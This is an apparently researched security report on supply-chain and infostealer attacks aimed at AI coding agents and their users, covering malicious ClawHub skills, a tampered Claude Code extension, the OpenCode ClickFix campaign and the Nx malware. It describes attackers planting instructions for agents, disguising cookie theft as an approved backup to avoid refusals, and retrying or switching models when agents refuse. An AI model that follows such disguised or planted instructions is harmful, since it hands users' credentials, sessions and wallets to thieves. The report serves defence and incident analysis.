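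The ClawHavoc instructions were meant for a person who could paste a command. Neither Koi nor VirusTotal reports how many people followed them or whether any agent did so on its own, so the number of victims is unknown.

### What the malware took

On Macs the "prerequisite" was Atomic Stealer, also known as AMOS, an infostealer that its makers rent out on the messaging service Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Koi lists what it collects:

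- passwords from the keychain and other system credentials
- data from seven browsers, among them Chrome, Safari and Firefox
- more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram sessions and chat logs
- files from the desktop, the documents folder and other common places
- SSH keys and the history of commands typed in the terminal

VirusTotal adds browser cookies. The Windows program was different malware, a trojan that could record keystrokes.

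Six of the 341 skills worked in other ways. Two offered a search of the prediction market Polymarket that seemed to work. Among hundreds of lines of normal code, the attacker had hidden an instruction to fetch commands from a server and run them whenever the user searched. When Koi contacted the server, the server returned a command that would have given the attacker live control of the computer. A supposed weather skill sent the contents of OpenClaw's settings and credentials file to an outside address. The other three asked cryptocurrency traders to install a fake login tool. Koi counts these as a separate campaign, but the Mac version of the tool came from the same server as the ClawHavoc malware, so the same people may have been responsible.

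### Why the counts differ

Several figures for malicious skills on ClawHub have circulated, and people sometimes line them up as if they showed growth. They differ in date, method and definition:

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Result | What the result includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1–2 February | 2,857 | 341 | Skills that a researcher confirmed as malicious |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | More than 3,016 | "Hundreds" | Skills with malicious characteristics, some of them merely insecure |
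| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Malicious skills, apparently a running total |

The date of Koi's first audit comes from Secure Blink, a security news site.

VirusTotal's "hundreds" is the hardest figure to interpret. A language model read each skill and flagged dangerous behavior, but VirusTotal explains that many of the flagged skills were only badly written, with passwords left in the code or more permissions than they needed. Within that total, the count is firmer for one ClawHub user, hightower6eu. VirusTotal had analyzed 314 of that user's skills and found every one malicious.

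Most of those 314 are probably ClawHavoc skills that Koi also counted, so adding them to Koi's 335 would be wrong. Both companies published digital fingerprints of the malware they found, and the fingerprints of the Windows program and the main Mac program are identical.

Unit 42 cites a higher share from Bitdefender, another security company, which reported in early February that about 17% of the skills it had analyzed carried malicious payloads. Between Koi's two audits, the share fell from 12% to just under 8%, although the number of malicious skills more than doubled, because ClawHub grew almost fourfold in those two weeks. A later report gives 1,184 malicious skills, more than three times Koi's 341, but the two counts are comparable only if they treated removed skills and duplicates in the same way.

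Koi's categories for ClawHavoc, such as 57 YouTube tools and 28 automatic updaters, add up to 345, ten more than its total for the campaign. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that one campaign accounted for nearly all the malicious skills.

### How common is prompt injection?

The same audit provides one of the few measured rates of planted instructions outside a laboratory, but the rate depends on how prompt injection is defined. If it means any text an attacker places where an agent will read and may follow it, all 335 ClawHavoc skills qualify, or about 12% of ClawHub in early February 2026. The rate would be much lower if the term covered only text written to turn a model against its user, because the ClawHavoc installation instructions could fool a person just as well. Koi gives no separate count of skills aimed only at the model.

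Either way, this is a share of listings on one poorly guarded marketplace during a burst of attacks. It does not mean that a user who installed a skill had a 12% chance of getting a malicious one. The attackers uploaded the same trick under many names, including dozens of near-identical YouTube and wallet tools, and a popular legitimate skill might have had more users than all of them combined.

Liu and colleagues measured in the laboratory how often an agent obeyed an attack after reading it. A developer's risk also depends on how often the agent encounters attacks. For a coding agent, this would mostly happen in source code, documentation and web pages, none of which the ClawHub audits covered. The instruction file for Codex that Forever Security described in October 2026 shows that attackers also try this outside marketplaces, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

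These counts also miss subtler attacks. OpenClaw's team admits that a carefully written prompt injection will not appear in a database of known threats.

### ClawHub starts screening

Before February 2026, ClawHub's moderation was light. Secure Blink reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a skill-reporting feature for users on 2 or 3 February, as the first audits came out. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the larger change to 7 February, when OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill.

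ClawHub now bundles each new skill into an archive and calculates its fingerprint. If VirusTotal has already analyzed an identical archive, ClawHub uses that result. Otherwise it uploads the skill, and a language model reads the instructions and any scripts and describes what they would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills the model judges benign, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day.

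This is a sensible response to ClawHavoc. The "Yahoo Finance" skill contained nothing for an ordinary antivirus engine to find, but VirusTotal's model detected that its text told users to download and run an unknown program. OpenClaw's team still warns users that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe."

The scan covers the skill, but the attackers kept their malware elsewhere. They can link to a harmless program, wait for the skill to be approved and then replace the program with malware. The skill's text, and therefore its fingerprint, stays the same. A strict scanner could treat every link to an outside program as suspicious, but many legitimate skills also need other software.

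Koi published its figure of 824 nine days after the announcement. By then ClawHavoc had spread to every existing category on ClawHub, and Koi had found about 25 new kinds of malicious skill, including PDF tools, coding agents and fake security scanners. The 824 figure cannot measure how well the scanner worked, because Koi does not separate skills uploaded before 7 February from later ones or state how many a user could still download.

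Trend Micro, another security company, studied a set of skills that spread Atomic Stealer and overlapped heavily with Koi's 341. ClawHub had taken them all down, but their code was still in ClawHub's public GitHub repository, and other skill sites, such as SkillsMP and skills.sh, carried malicious copies too. Scanning new uploads would not remove the code from any of these places.

### Counterfeit tools and fake installation pages

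Koi counted 29 ClawHavoc skills with names close to that of ClawHub's command-line program, differing by a doubled letter or a few added characters, so a user who mistyped the name could end up with malware. The supposed prerequisite on Windows had a name that suggested an official OpenClaw component. The installation script in the fake login tool for traders showed Mac users what appeared to be an Apple address.

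The installation pages worked because developers are used to such pages. Many legitimate programs ask the user to paste a line from a web page into the terminal, and the line is often too long or cryptic to check. VirusTotal notes that users of skills have learned to trust such steps. ClickFix, the trick behind the OpenCode campaign, exploits the same habit but uses a puzzle instead of an installer.

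Even a careful user could install a malicious skill. Koi responded to its own findings by releasing a skill that checks other skills for malware, and two weeks later it was warning about malicious skills that claimed to do the same job. Someone who had read about ClawHavoc and went to ClawHub for protection would have had to distinguish Koi's scanner from the malicious ones.

### The Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

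*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the "Claude Code-branded" extension Microsoft analyzed in October 2026 had the same extension ID as Anthropic's real one. A user who searched for the official extension, or whose editor updated it automatically, could therefore receive the tampered copy.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a data store, and Fireworks exposed the key. The store held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training. Cursor had tried to remove credentials from these records but missed a few. The attacker used those to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one to place altered files on the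 server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users.

The attack on an agent's extension began with credentials in the records of other agent sessions. Anything an agent reads can end up in such a record, and the developer may not know that a copy exists or who holds it. Cursor says less than 0.01% of customers had their API credentials exposed, but that was enough to start the attack.

Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and keeps copies on its own server. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported the following day that Open VSX itself had carried the malicious version, and raised the possibility that someone had compromised a publisher at Anthropic. But Cursor's later investigation found that Open VSX never had the malware and that the attacker changed only Cursor's copies. Microsoft's marketplace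 was also clean.

OpenSourceMalware's analysis of the extension is more reliable. The package matched the genuine version except for one file, which had 66 extra lines at the start. These lines ran first and then let the normal extension start, so the user saw a working product.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the added code collected details such as the user name, the public internet address and the names of environment variables, but not their values. To gain lasting access, it then added the attacker's key to the computer's list of keys accepted for login, tried to turn on the SSH service, which accepts remote logins, and set up a connection to the attacker's server that restarted about once a minute if it failed.

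The remote login mostly didn't work. The operating system requires administrator rights to turn on the SSH service, which an extension normally lacks, and the code also contained errors. But the extension still added the key and sent the details, and uninstalling it left the other parts running. Cursor gave affected users a script to remove those parts and advised them to change every credential the computer could reach.

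At most 5,000 users requested the affected files before Cursor removed them, and fewer may have installed them. Cursor does not report that the attacker logged in to any of these computers. Its first notice listed only version 2.1.313 and it later added 2.1.312, so a user running 2.1.312 who checked on the first day could have wrongly concluded that their copy was unaffected.

### What vetting could have caught

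Checking the publisher would have helped least. Amazon itself published version 1.84.0, and the tampered Claude Code extension carried Anthropic's ID. A publisher's name proved very little on ClawHub, since almost anyone could publish there. ClawHub could have learned more from publishers' accounts than users could. One account had uploaded over 300 skills for unrelated purposes, all with an outside program to install. A limit on uploads per account would at least have slowed it down.

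Reading the contents works better, but only if the reader has something to compare them with. Comparing the tampered Claude Code extension with Anthropic's own copy would have exposed the 66 extra lines at once, and comparing Amazon's 1.84.0 with the previous version should have turned up the injected call. Expecting users to do this for every update is unrealistic. Amazon could have done it before the release, but its process included the new code automatically.

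Users did not need to understand code to avoid ClawHavoc. They only had to ask why a tool for summarizing videos required a password-protected program from a stranger's account. The Polymarket skills were much harder to catch. Their harmful line was in the part that did the searching, and Koi believes the author put it there because they expected reviewers to concentrate on the installation steps.

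How well automatic scanning protects users depends on where it takes place. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced that Open VSX would scan extensions at publication. A year later, this did not protect Cursor's users, because the attacker altered the files after they had left Open VSX. Cursor could have caught the change by regularly comparing its copies with the originals. A scanner that looks for known malware would have had little to detect in the Amazon Q attack, because the destructive part was a request in ordinary language. A model that reads code and prompts together, as VirusTotal's does for skills, would have had a better chance of catching the attack.

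Developers can also pin a version, which means installing one exact release and changing it only on purpose. Someone who had pinned an earlier version of Amazon Q would not have received 1.84.0, and a rule to wait two days before accepting any update would have kept out the tampered Claude Code extension. However, these measures also delay security fixes. Pinning also fails if the pinned release is the bad one, which is why AWS had to tell customers to remove 1.84.0 rather than wait for them to update.

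A version number alone is weak protection, because the attacker on Cursor's server could supply different files under the same number. A fingerprint of the file is stronger, as long as it comes from a source the attacker does not control. With Claude Code, a fingerprint from Anthropic would have revealed the swap. With Amazon Q, the fingerprint would have matched, because Amazon itself had released the malicious file. For the Polymarket skills, even a matching fingerprint and a careful reading of every line would not have shown which commands would run, since they came from the attacker's server each time the user searched and could be different the next day.

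## A legitimate agent told to copy browser cookies: the OpenCode campaign

On 8 December 2026, Patil and Robielos of Microsoft described a campaign in which an attacker put a legitimate release of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on the Windows computers of people who had looked up cryptocurrency prices. The attacker set the agent to approve its own actions and gave it written instructions to copy the victims' browser cookies. Even a fingerprint check would not have exposed the agent, because it was genuine. Faisal (2026), in *A Fake CAPTCHA Is Installing a Real AI Agent on Windows PCs*, notes that the attack used no flaw in OpenCode.

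### From a price page to an unattended agent

The attack began on a hacked website that offered cryptocurrency prices. The page showed a fake Google reCAPTCHA with instructions to press a few keys to pass it. The page had already copied a command to the clipboard, and the keystrokes opened the Windows Run box, pasted the command and ran it.

The attacker could do nothing on the computer until somebody pressed those keys. After that, few automatic defences could stop the attack. There was no attachment to scan and no browser flaw to patch, and KBY Technologies points out that the Run box is outside the browser's protections. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) had warned that such campaigns can get past automated security because a person launches the command. It advised organizations to turn off the Run box for people who don't need it and to teach staff to recognize the trick.

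The command downloaded an installer, which set up three things:

- A browser extension called PDF Viewer, which contained no code for displaying PDFs. The installer closed Chrome, Edge, Brave and Opera and altered their records to make it look as though the user had added the extension.
- A task runner, a script that fetched instructions from the attacker and passed them to OpenCode. If the computer did not have OpenCode, the script downloaded it.
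- A scheduled task, which is an instruction to Windows to run something at set times. This one repeated the installation every hour.

The runner could download the agent, so the victim did not have to be a developer, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ClickFix Campaign Targets Crypto Users With OpenCode AI Coding Agent*.

### A theft described as a backup

The runner first checked the attacker's server for instructions specific to that computer. If there were none, it used instructions stored in a public code repository. The prompt described in published accounts is this fallback, which Capstone Technologies Group calls the default. The prompt presented the job as an emergency backup that had already been approved. The agent was to record the computer name, username, operating system and time zone, then copy the Chrome and Edge cookie files, compress them and upload them to the attacker.

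According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft thinks the backup story was probably meant to make the model less likely to refuse. That seems right, because a real backup also copies private files to another machine. The model would have had to detect that this one took an odd selection of files and sent them to an unknown server.

The attacker had taken the user's place and the agent had no other task for the instructions to conflict with, so this was not quite prompt injection. Even a harness that perfectly separated the user's requests from untrusted content would have treated these instructions as the user's.

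Permission prompts could not stop the attacker either, because the attacker controlled the settings. The only safeguard left within the agent was that the model might refuse, and the attacker had prepared for that with a runner that retried failed tasks and could switch to other models. Microsoft found that the runner used models from free tiers, so the attacker did not have to pay for them.

### What the extension could already steal

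Without any AI, the extension could send the attacker the browser's cookies, up to 5,000 history entries, screenshots of the visible tab and whatever the user typed into forms. It could also remove a protection that websites use to limit which code runs in their pages, and then run the attacker's code there. Microsoft found functions in it related to cryptocurrency exchanges and to rewriting mail.

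The extension was probably better at stealing cookies than the fallback prompt. It covered four browsers, while the prompt covered only Chrome and Edge. A browser also gives a permitted extension its cookies in readable form, whereas the files the agent copied are normally encrypted. KBY Technologies and Faisal do not list obtaining the decryption key among the steps, so it is unclear how many of the copied cookies the attacker could use.

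For the attacker, the agent's advantage over ordinary malware was the way it received instructions. The agent could reach files outside the browser, which an extension normally cannot, but any malware running under the user's account could do the same.

### What an agent adds for an attacker

The attacker could give an infected computer a new task just by rewriting a prompt on the server, without changing the installed files. Each computer could get a different task. For example, an attacker might ask for wallet files on a trader's computer and server keys on a developer's. The prompt would not need to include their locations, because an agent can search for them, as agents did in tests by Liu and colleagues.

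This also gives security software less to detect. OpenCode is a legitimate program that many developers run on purpose, and a request in ordinary language looks nothing like known malware. Antivirus engines missed the "Yahoo Finance" skill on ClawHub for a similar reason.

This is a modest change from earlier attacks. Criminals have long controlled malware from a server, and the Polymarket skills also fetched new commands without any change to the installed files. "No new malware" is true only of each further task, because the installer, the extension and the runner were all malicious code that a security program could detect. The fallback prompt listed a few fixed steps, which a short script could have carried out faster and without the risk that an agent would refuse.

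An agent would be more useful for a vaguer job, such as finding whatever is valuable on an unfamiliar computer. The published accounts don't show that the attacker had started using the agent this way. They describe the fallback prompt but no task written for a particular victim.

### What Microsoft saw and what it only found

Microsoft found a second prompt in the attacker's repository, presented as a rescue operation, for collecting cryptocurrency wallets, private keys, browser sessions, the secrets behind two-factor codes, and seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a wallet on another device. The theft of a seed phrase would be much worse than the theft of a session, which a website can cancel. The owner of a stolen seed phrase can't cancel it and can only protect the money by moving it before the thief does.

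Microsoft did not see anyone use that prompt in the Windows campaign it analyzed. The prompt is good evidence of what the attacker wanted, or at least considered, but it doesn't show that the agent emptied anyone's wallet. The fallback prompt's title also described it as the first of three stages, which suggests that the attacker planned more than the cookie theft.

A list of what the extension's code can do does not show how often the attacker used each capability, and neither Faisal nor AIAIAI.FYI's *Microsoft finds ClickFix campaign using OpenCode AI agent* (2026) gives the number of victims.

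Faisal does cite a much larger figure from Microsoft's annual security report. Between February and early May 2026, Microsoft's security software detected people running pasted ClickFix-style commands on more than 1.1 million devices, roughly eight times as many as before. The figure covers all detected ClickFix campaigns, most of which presumably had nothing to do with coding agents, and the period ended seven months before Microsoft described this campaign. It does show that getting people to paste a command is a realistic way for attackers to get in.

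### The Nx packages: agents already on the machine

Better figures exist for an earlier attack of this kind. Nx is a widely used build system, a program that turns source code into finished software. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that several malicious versions appeared on npm's public registry on 26 August 2025. They contained a script that ran automatically after installation, so a developer who installed or updated Nx in the normal way started the malware without pasting anything.

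The script looked for cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and other secrets. In the first phase of the attack, it also used AI command-line tools, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to help with the search. Its prompts reached the agents on at least some computers, unlike the prompt in Amazon's extension a month earlier, which was blocked by a syntax error.

The malware then posted what it had collected to public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could also take it. PCrisk's *AI-Driven Supply Chain Attack On Nx Dubbed s1ngularity*, which relays Wiz's findings, reports that the first phase exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, including at least a GitHub token for each. *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* reports that the security company GitGuardian detected 1,346 repositories and 2,349 leaked secrets, most of them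 GitHub credentials. Wiz counted users and GitGuardian counted repositories and secrets, so the figures do not necessarily conflict.

The AI step worked much less well than the rest of the attack. The malware asked the agents to write an inventory file, but GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* found that only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware targeted AI tools (26%) produced one. GitGuardian's analysis suggests that many of the tools refused. Some explicitly refused to run commands that looked like an attempt to collect credentials.

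The other 74% could include failures that happened because the user was logged out or the agent ran out of time, so it is not a refusal rate. The 26% may also overstate the method's success, because the existence of a file doesn't prove that its contents were useful to the attacker.

GitGuardian suggests that the refusals may be an "unintentional but valuable security control". Their value was limited, because a refusal kept the agent from helping with the search but the script could still take a GitHub token by itself. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* uses the term "AI-powered malware", which overstates the AI's role in an attack where ordinary code could do the stealing.

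### Why refusals may protect less in the OpenCode campaign

The attacker in the OpenCode campaign supplied the agent, chose the models and could try again after a failure, whereas the Nx malware had to work with whichever agent it found. If each attempt independently had the 26% chance of success seen in the Nx attack, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

Real attempts would not be independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Repeating a request to the same model therefore gains the attacker less than this calculation suggests. Switching to a more compliant model could gain more, so refusals are a weak defence when the attacker can choose the model. The true rate for the OpenCode campaign is unknown, and models have changed a good deal since August 2025.

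Monitoring is more promising. PCrisk recommends tracking when and how AI command-line tools run on computers that hold secrets, and AIAIAI.FYI advises treating agents like OpenCode as "execution software", or programs that can run other commands. This advice would have been hard to apply to the Nx victims, who were developers and might have used an agent dozens of times that day. A coding agent that starts itself every hour is much easier to notice on the computer of someone who only wanted to check the price of Bitcoin.

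### Why removing the extension was not enough

A victim of the OpenCode campaign would most likely notice the unfamiliar PDF Viewer extension and delete it. Within an hour, the scheduled task would download a fresh installer, repair the browser's records so that the extension returned, restart the task runner and report back to the attacker's server. The installer did not check the extension against a particular fingerprint, so the attacker could replace the package at any time, and the reinstalled version might do more than the deleted one.

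Uninstalling OpenCode would fail in the same way, because the runner would download it again. Uninstalling it might also remove a copy that a developer had installed and wanted.

Microsoft therefore advises victims to remove the extension, the task runner and the scheduled task, then check whether the attack exposed any browser sessions or credentials. Faisal adds more general advice to disconnect the computer from the network, avoid using it to sign in to an exchange or email account, and use a clean device to end open sessions and change credentials. The clean device matters because the extension could read what a user typed into forms, including a new password. To prevent a repeat, AIAIAI.FYI suggests that organizations restrict browsers' developer mode and unpacked extensions, which a browser loads from a folder on the computer instead of a store.

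Ending the sessions is a separate step from cleaning the computer, because a cookie the attacker has already uploaded may keep working after the malware is completely removed.

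## Stolen Claude sessions and the attempts to make cookies useless to thieves

In the last full week of August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users by email that malware had copied their login sessions. Criminals had used the sessions to get into the accounts and use up the victims' usage allowance. Anthropic had no reason to think that the malware had come through Claude or was connected to it. The thieves used ordinary infostealers, which took Claude logins along with other valuable data.

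The thefts succeeded because a session cookie normally works on any computer. Browser makers are trying to change this, and their newest method can make a copied cookie expire within minutes. The method does much less against a program that stays on the victim's computer, and it doesn't cover the login tokens that coding agents keep in files.

### What the thieves took and how victims found out

The email quoted in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) listed five infostealers on Windows (Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed) and, on a small number of Macs, Atomic Stealer, the malware behind many of the ClawHub skills. Phones and tablets did not seem to be involved.

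Thieves can easily turn a stolen Claude session into money. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* describes services that pool stolen credentials and resell access to AI models well below the normal price. If the victim had saved a payment card, the thief could also use it to buy extra usage. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* had already described a scheme involving $600 in which hijackers abused Claude's gift purchases.

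Victims have little to notice while this goes on, because their password still works and they stay logged in. An allowance that runs out early or an unfamiliar charge might be a clue, but many victims probably learned of the theft only when Anthropic signed them out. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) quotes the start of Anthropic's email, which told users they would need to log back in and add their card again.

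Anthropic had signed users out to cancel the stolen sessions, removed saved cards and refunded unauthorized charges. It told victims to find and remove the malware first, then to set a new password and turn on two-factor authentication for the email account they use with Claude, change any passwords saved in a browser, and check their card statements.

The order matters because a user who logs in again on an infected computer creates a new cookie for the malware to copy. Anthropic warned that it might sign people out again if it saw more signs of misuse.

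Zorz also expects criminals to imitate the email. Requests to log in and re-enter a card number are typical of phishing, so it is safer to open Claude directly than to follow a link.

### Why a second factor did not help

A server checks the second factor only at login, so a thief who has the session cookie can skip that check. The spread of second factors may have made cookies more attractive to thieves. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* argues that criminals now favor session tokens and cookies because passwords alone have become less useful.

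A second factor is still worth having because the same malware copies saved passwords, which would otherwise let a thief log in again after the stolen session had ended. Anthropic's advice probably concentrates on the email account because whoever controls the inbox may be able to start a new Claude session. Some services also ask for the second factor again before an important change, such as a new payment method, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen session.

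### Thousands of computers in a free sample

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* illustrates what happens to stolen sessions. Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, examined a 7 GB collection that criminals released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The collection was free because sellers of stolen data give some away to attract paying subscribers. Each of its 5,871 folders held the data from one infected computer. One victim had downloaded a tampered copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. A Claude user who shared Anthropic's email on Reddit also blamed a pirated game, which came from a Russian underground forum.

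Many of the stolen tokens were JSON web tokens, or JWTs. A JWT is a signed piece of text that typically identifies the user and gives the time when it expires. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026), Okta found:

- 44,791 different JWTs, of which 555 were probably for logging in to AI services
- 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them set by OpenAI
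- 1,843 tokens of either kind that had not expired on the day of the release
- 24 working API keys, which programs use to access a service, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter

Encryption does not make a stolen token useless. The thief doesn't have to read it, only to send it to the service, which can.

The 1,843 unexpired tokens are hard to turn into a rate because it is unclear which tokens Okta counted them among. They made up about 4% of all the JWTs and encrypted tokens, but 53% if Okta looked only at the encrypted tokens and the 555 JWTs for AI services. A service can also cancel a token before it expires, so some of the 1,843 may no longer have worked. On the other hand, these were free samples, and paying customers presumably get fresher data.

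### Infostealers that look for coding agents

The malware in Anthropic's email took Claude sessions along with everything else, but some newer infostealers search for AI tools by name. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes one that criminals can rent by subscription, with a separate module for stealing data from eight programs, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Codex.

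In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported the same change in an infostealer called Aoki. Earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, according to *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026). The newest version also takes settings and secrets files from Claude and Codex, cookies from the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps, tokens for Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and other assistants, and AWS credentials.

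Symantec concludes that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. A list of targets is weak evidence for this, because adding a few file names to an infostealer takes almost no effort. The August thefts are better evidence that there are buyers. Symantec argues more convincingly that an AI tool's token, unlike a card number, can give access to the code repositories and cloud services connected to the account.

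Eight days after Symantec's report, Boero (2026) reported in *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* that the security company Check Point had identified an infostealer called Aokigahara. It too targets Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot sessions, cloud access and developers' secrets.

It is unclear from the public reports whether Aoki and Aokigahara are the same malware. The names, dates and targets make it plausible, and "Aoki" could easily be short for Aokigahara. But security companies often name malware independently, and Symantec found no link between Aoki and any existing family. MalwareBazaar (2026), a public database of malware samples, has an August entry labelled AokigaharaStealer that does not mention Aoki.

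The sample in that entry uses the same set of Windows functions as 1,067 samples of Vidar and 327 of another infostealer, Remus. This probably reflects the programming language, Go, more than a common author, so a resemblance is not enough to show that two samples are related. To find out whether Aoki and Aokigahara are the same malware, someone would have to compare their code or find the same file in both companies' collections. Until then, it would be a mistake to count them as two separate threats. Someone protecting a computer can treat them alike, since they look for much the same credentials.

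None of this shows how many developers have had a token stolen. The antivirus maker Gen Digital detected infostealers on the computers of more than 3.3 million of its users in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers every kind of infostealer, including those that don't target AI tools.

### Encrypting the cookies on the disk

Browsers have encrypted their stored cookies for years, usually with a key that the operating system protects. Chrome originally relied on a Windows feature that ties the key to the user's account, so someone who steals the disk or has a different account on the same computer cannot read the cookies.

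A program running under the user's account can request that Windows decrypt Chrome's cookies. Windows decrypts them because the request comes from the right user, and it does not check whether the program is Chrome. An infostealer that the user has started can therefore get readable cookies without breaking any encryption.

Apple's keychain is stricter, because it can check which program is requesting access and require the user's password. Infostealers on Macs get around this by tricking the user, for example with a fake system dialog that requests the password. Since late 2025, Microsoft has seen several of these infostealers collect session data and secrets from browsers and keychains.

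In July 2024 Google added app-bound encryption to Chrome on Windows, so that a program could no longer decrypt cookies just by running as the logged-in user. A background service with higher rights than the user now helps to protect the key, and it refuses decryption requests that don't come from Chrome. To get past this check, malware has to obtain administrator rights or run its own code inside Chrome, and security software is more likely to notice either of these.

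Criminals adapted to these protections. Securelist's *Arkanix Stealer* describes an infostealer that its makers began advertising in October 2025. One version included a publicly available tool for extracting data from browsers. Xcitium's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Malware* reports that it could get past app-bound encryption, so people who rented Arkanix did not need to know how to do this themselves.

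Any encryption on the disk is also limited because the browser must decrypt a cookie to use it. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) points out that malware can read the computer's memory as well as its files. A browser extension with the user's permission can also get decrypted cookies, as the fake PDF Viewer did in the OpenCode campaign.

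App-bound encryption has probably stopped some simple infostealers and forced others to take more risks. It did not prevent the August thefts, which happened two years after Google introduced it. Most of them seem to have happened on Windows, though some victims may have used a browser other than Chrome.

### Tying the session to one computer

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) are designed on the assumption that a thief will sometimes get the cookie. They are meant to make the stolen copy stop working soon after it leaves the victim's computer.

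The method relies on a pair of keys. The private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Chrome keeps the private key in security hardware, which is the Trusted Platform Module on a Windows computer and the Secure Enclave on a Mac. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, introduced the public version, which works roughly like this:

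1. The user logs in as usual, and the site asks Chrome to start a bound session.
2. The security hardware creates a new pair of keys. Chrome sends the site the public key, and the private key never leaves the hardware.
3. The site gives Chrome a session cookie that is valid for only a short time.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, Chrome asks the site for a new one. The site asks for proof that this is still the same computer.
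5. The hardware signs the site's challenge. The site checks the signature against the public key and issues the next cookie.

The user sees none of this and stays logged in for as long as the site allows. A thief who has copied the cookie can use it until it expires, but cannot sign the challenge to renew it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two sites each issue a cookie at noon. One cookie is ordinary and valid for 30 days. The other comes from a site that uses DBSC and is valid for ten minutes. At 12:04, an infostealer copies both.

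| Time | Copy of the 30-day cookie | Copy of the ten-minute cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 12:04 | Works on the thief's computer | Works on the thief's computer |
| Monday, 12:10 | Still works | Expires, and the thief cannot renew it |
| Sunday, noon, when a buyer tries it | Works for another 24 days | Has been useless for almost six days |

The ten-minute cookie most disrupts the trade in stolen data, in which one criminal collects sessions and another buys them days later. An automated thief could still use the six minutes before the cookie expires to, for example, create an API key on some sites, and the key would keep working afterward. DBSC therefore works better if the site requires the second factor again before issuing a new credential.

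### Which browsers and sites use it

DBSC has reached users in stages, and sources give different version numbers for its release. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, announces it for Chrome 145, while The Hacker News' *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) says it became generally available in Chrome 146, in April 2026. Both can be right if a gradual release began with version 145, which is how Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, interprets Google's release notes. Those notes also list a gradual release on Macs from Chrome 147. It is safest to assume that a cookie stolen from Firefox or Safari will still work elsewhere.

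Both the browser and the website must support the protection. Google (2026) explains that a site must add one address where Chrome can register a key and another where it can renew cookies. The pages visitors see can stay as they are. Until a site adds these addresses, thieves can reuse its stolen cookies as easily as before, even in the newest version of Chrome.

Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that DBSC was now on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows. According to CyberInsider's *Chrome rolls out hardware bound session protection to combat infostealer malware*, Okta took part in the trials, and Google measured fewer successful hijackings at services that used DBSC. That is encouraging, but Google developed the method it was measuring, and the article doesn't give the size of the reduction.

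It is unclear how many other sites have adopted DBSC or whether Claude's website is one of them. The August thefts suggest that the stolen Claude sessions were not bound to a device, because criminals used and probably resold them. A developer usually can't tell whether a site uses DBSC by looking at it, so it's safer not to count on it.

### When the thief uses the victim's own computer

DBSC proves that a request comes from a session on the right computer, but not that the user wanted the request. A malicious extension can send requests through Chrome, which attaches the current cookie and renews it when necessary. The private key stays in the hardware, as intended, and the session looks normal to the site.

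Malware outside the browser can still copy each new cookie as Chrome receives it and send it to the attacker, or pass the attacker's requests through the victim's computer. Google's Workspace announcement says only that DBSC "reduces the risk of session theft" when malware is present.

The same limit applies to coding agents, some of which can control a browser where the user is already logged in. If a planted instruction causes such an agent to change a setting or send a message, the agent does so through the user's real session on the user's own computer. Defences against stolen cookies can't prevent this, because no cookie has been stolen.

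DBSC is still useful against an attacker who has reached the computer. Malware can steal an ordinary cookie in a few seconds, send it to the attacker and delete itself, and the attacker can then use the session for weeks. If the cookie is bound, the attacker has to keep something running on the victim's computer, which gives security software more time to find it. Once the victim removes the malware, the last cookie the attacker copied soon expires.

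### The tokens that coding agents keep in files

App-bound encryption and DBSC protect cookies in the browser. A command-line program such as Claude Code connects to its service directly, using a login token that it stores itself (on Linux, in an ordinary file). Chrome does not handle this token, so it cannot encrypt it or tie it to the computer's hardware. Chrome also does not protect the cookies stored by the desktop apps that Aoki searches.

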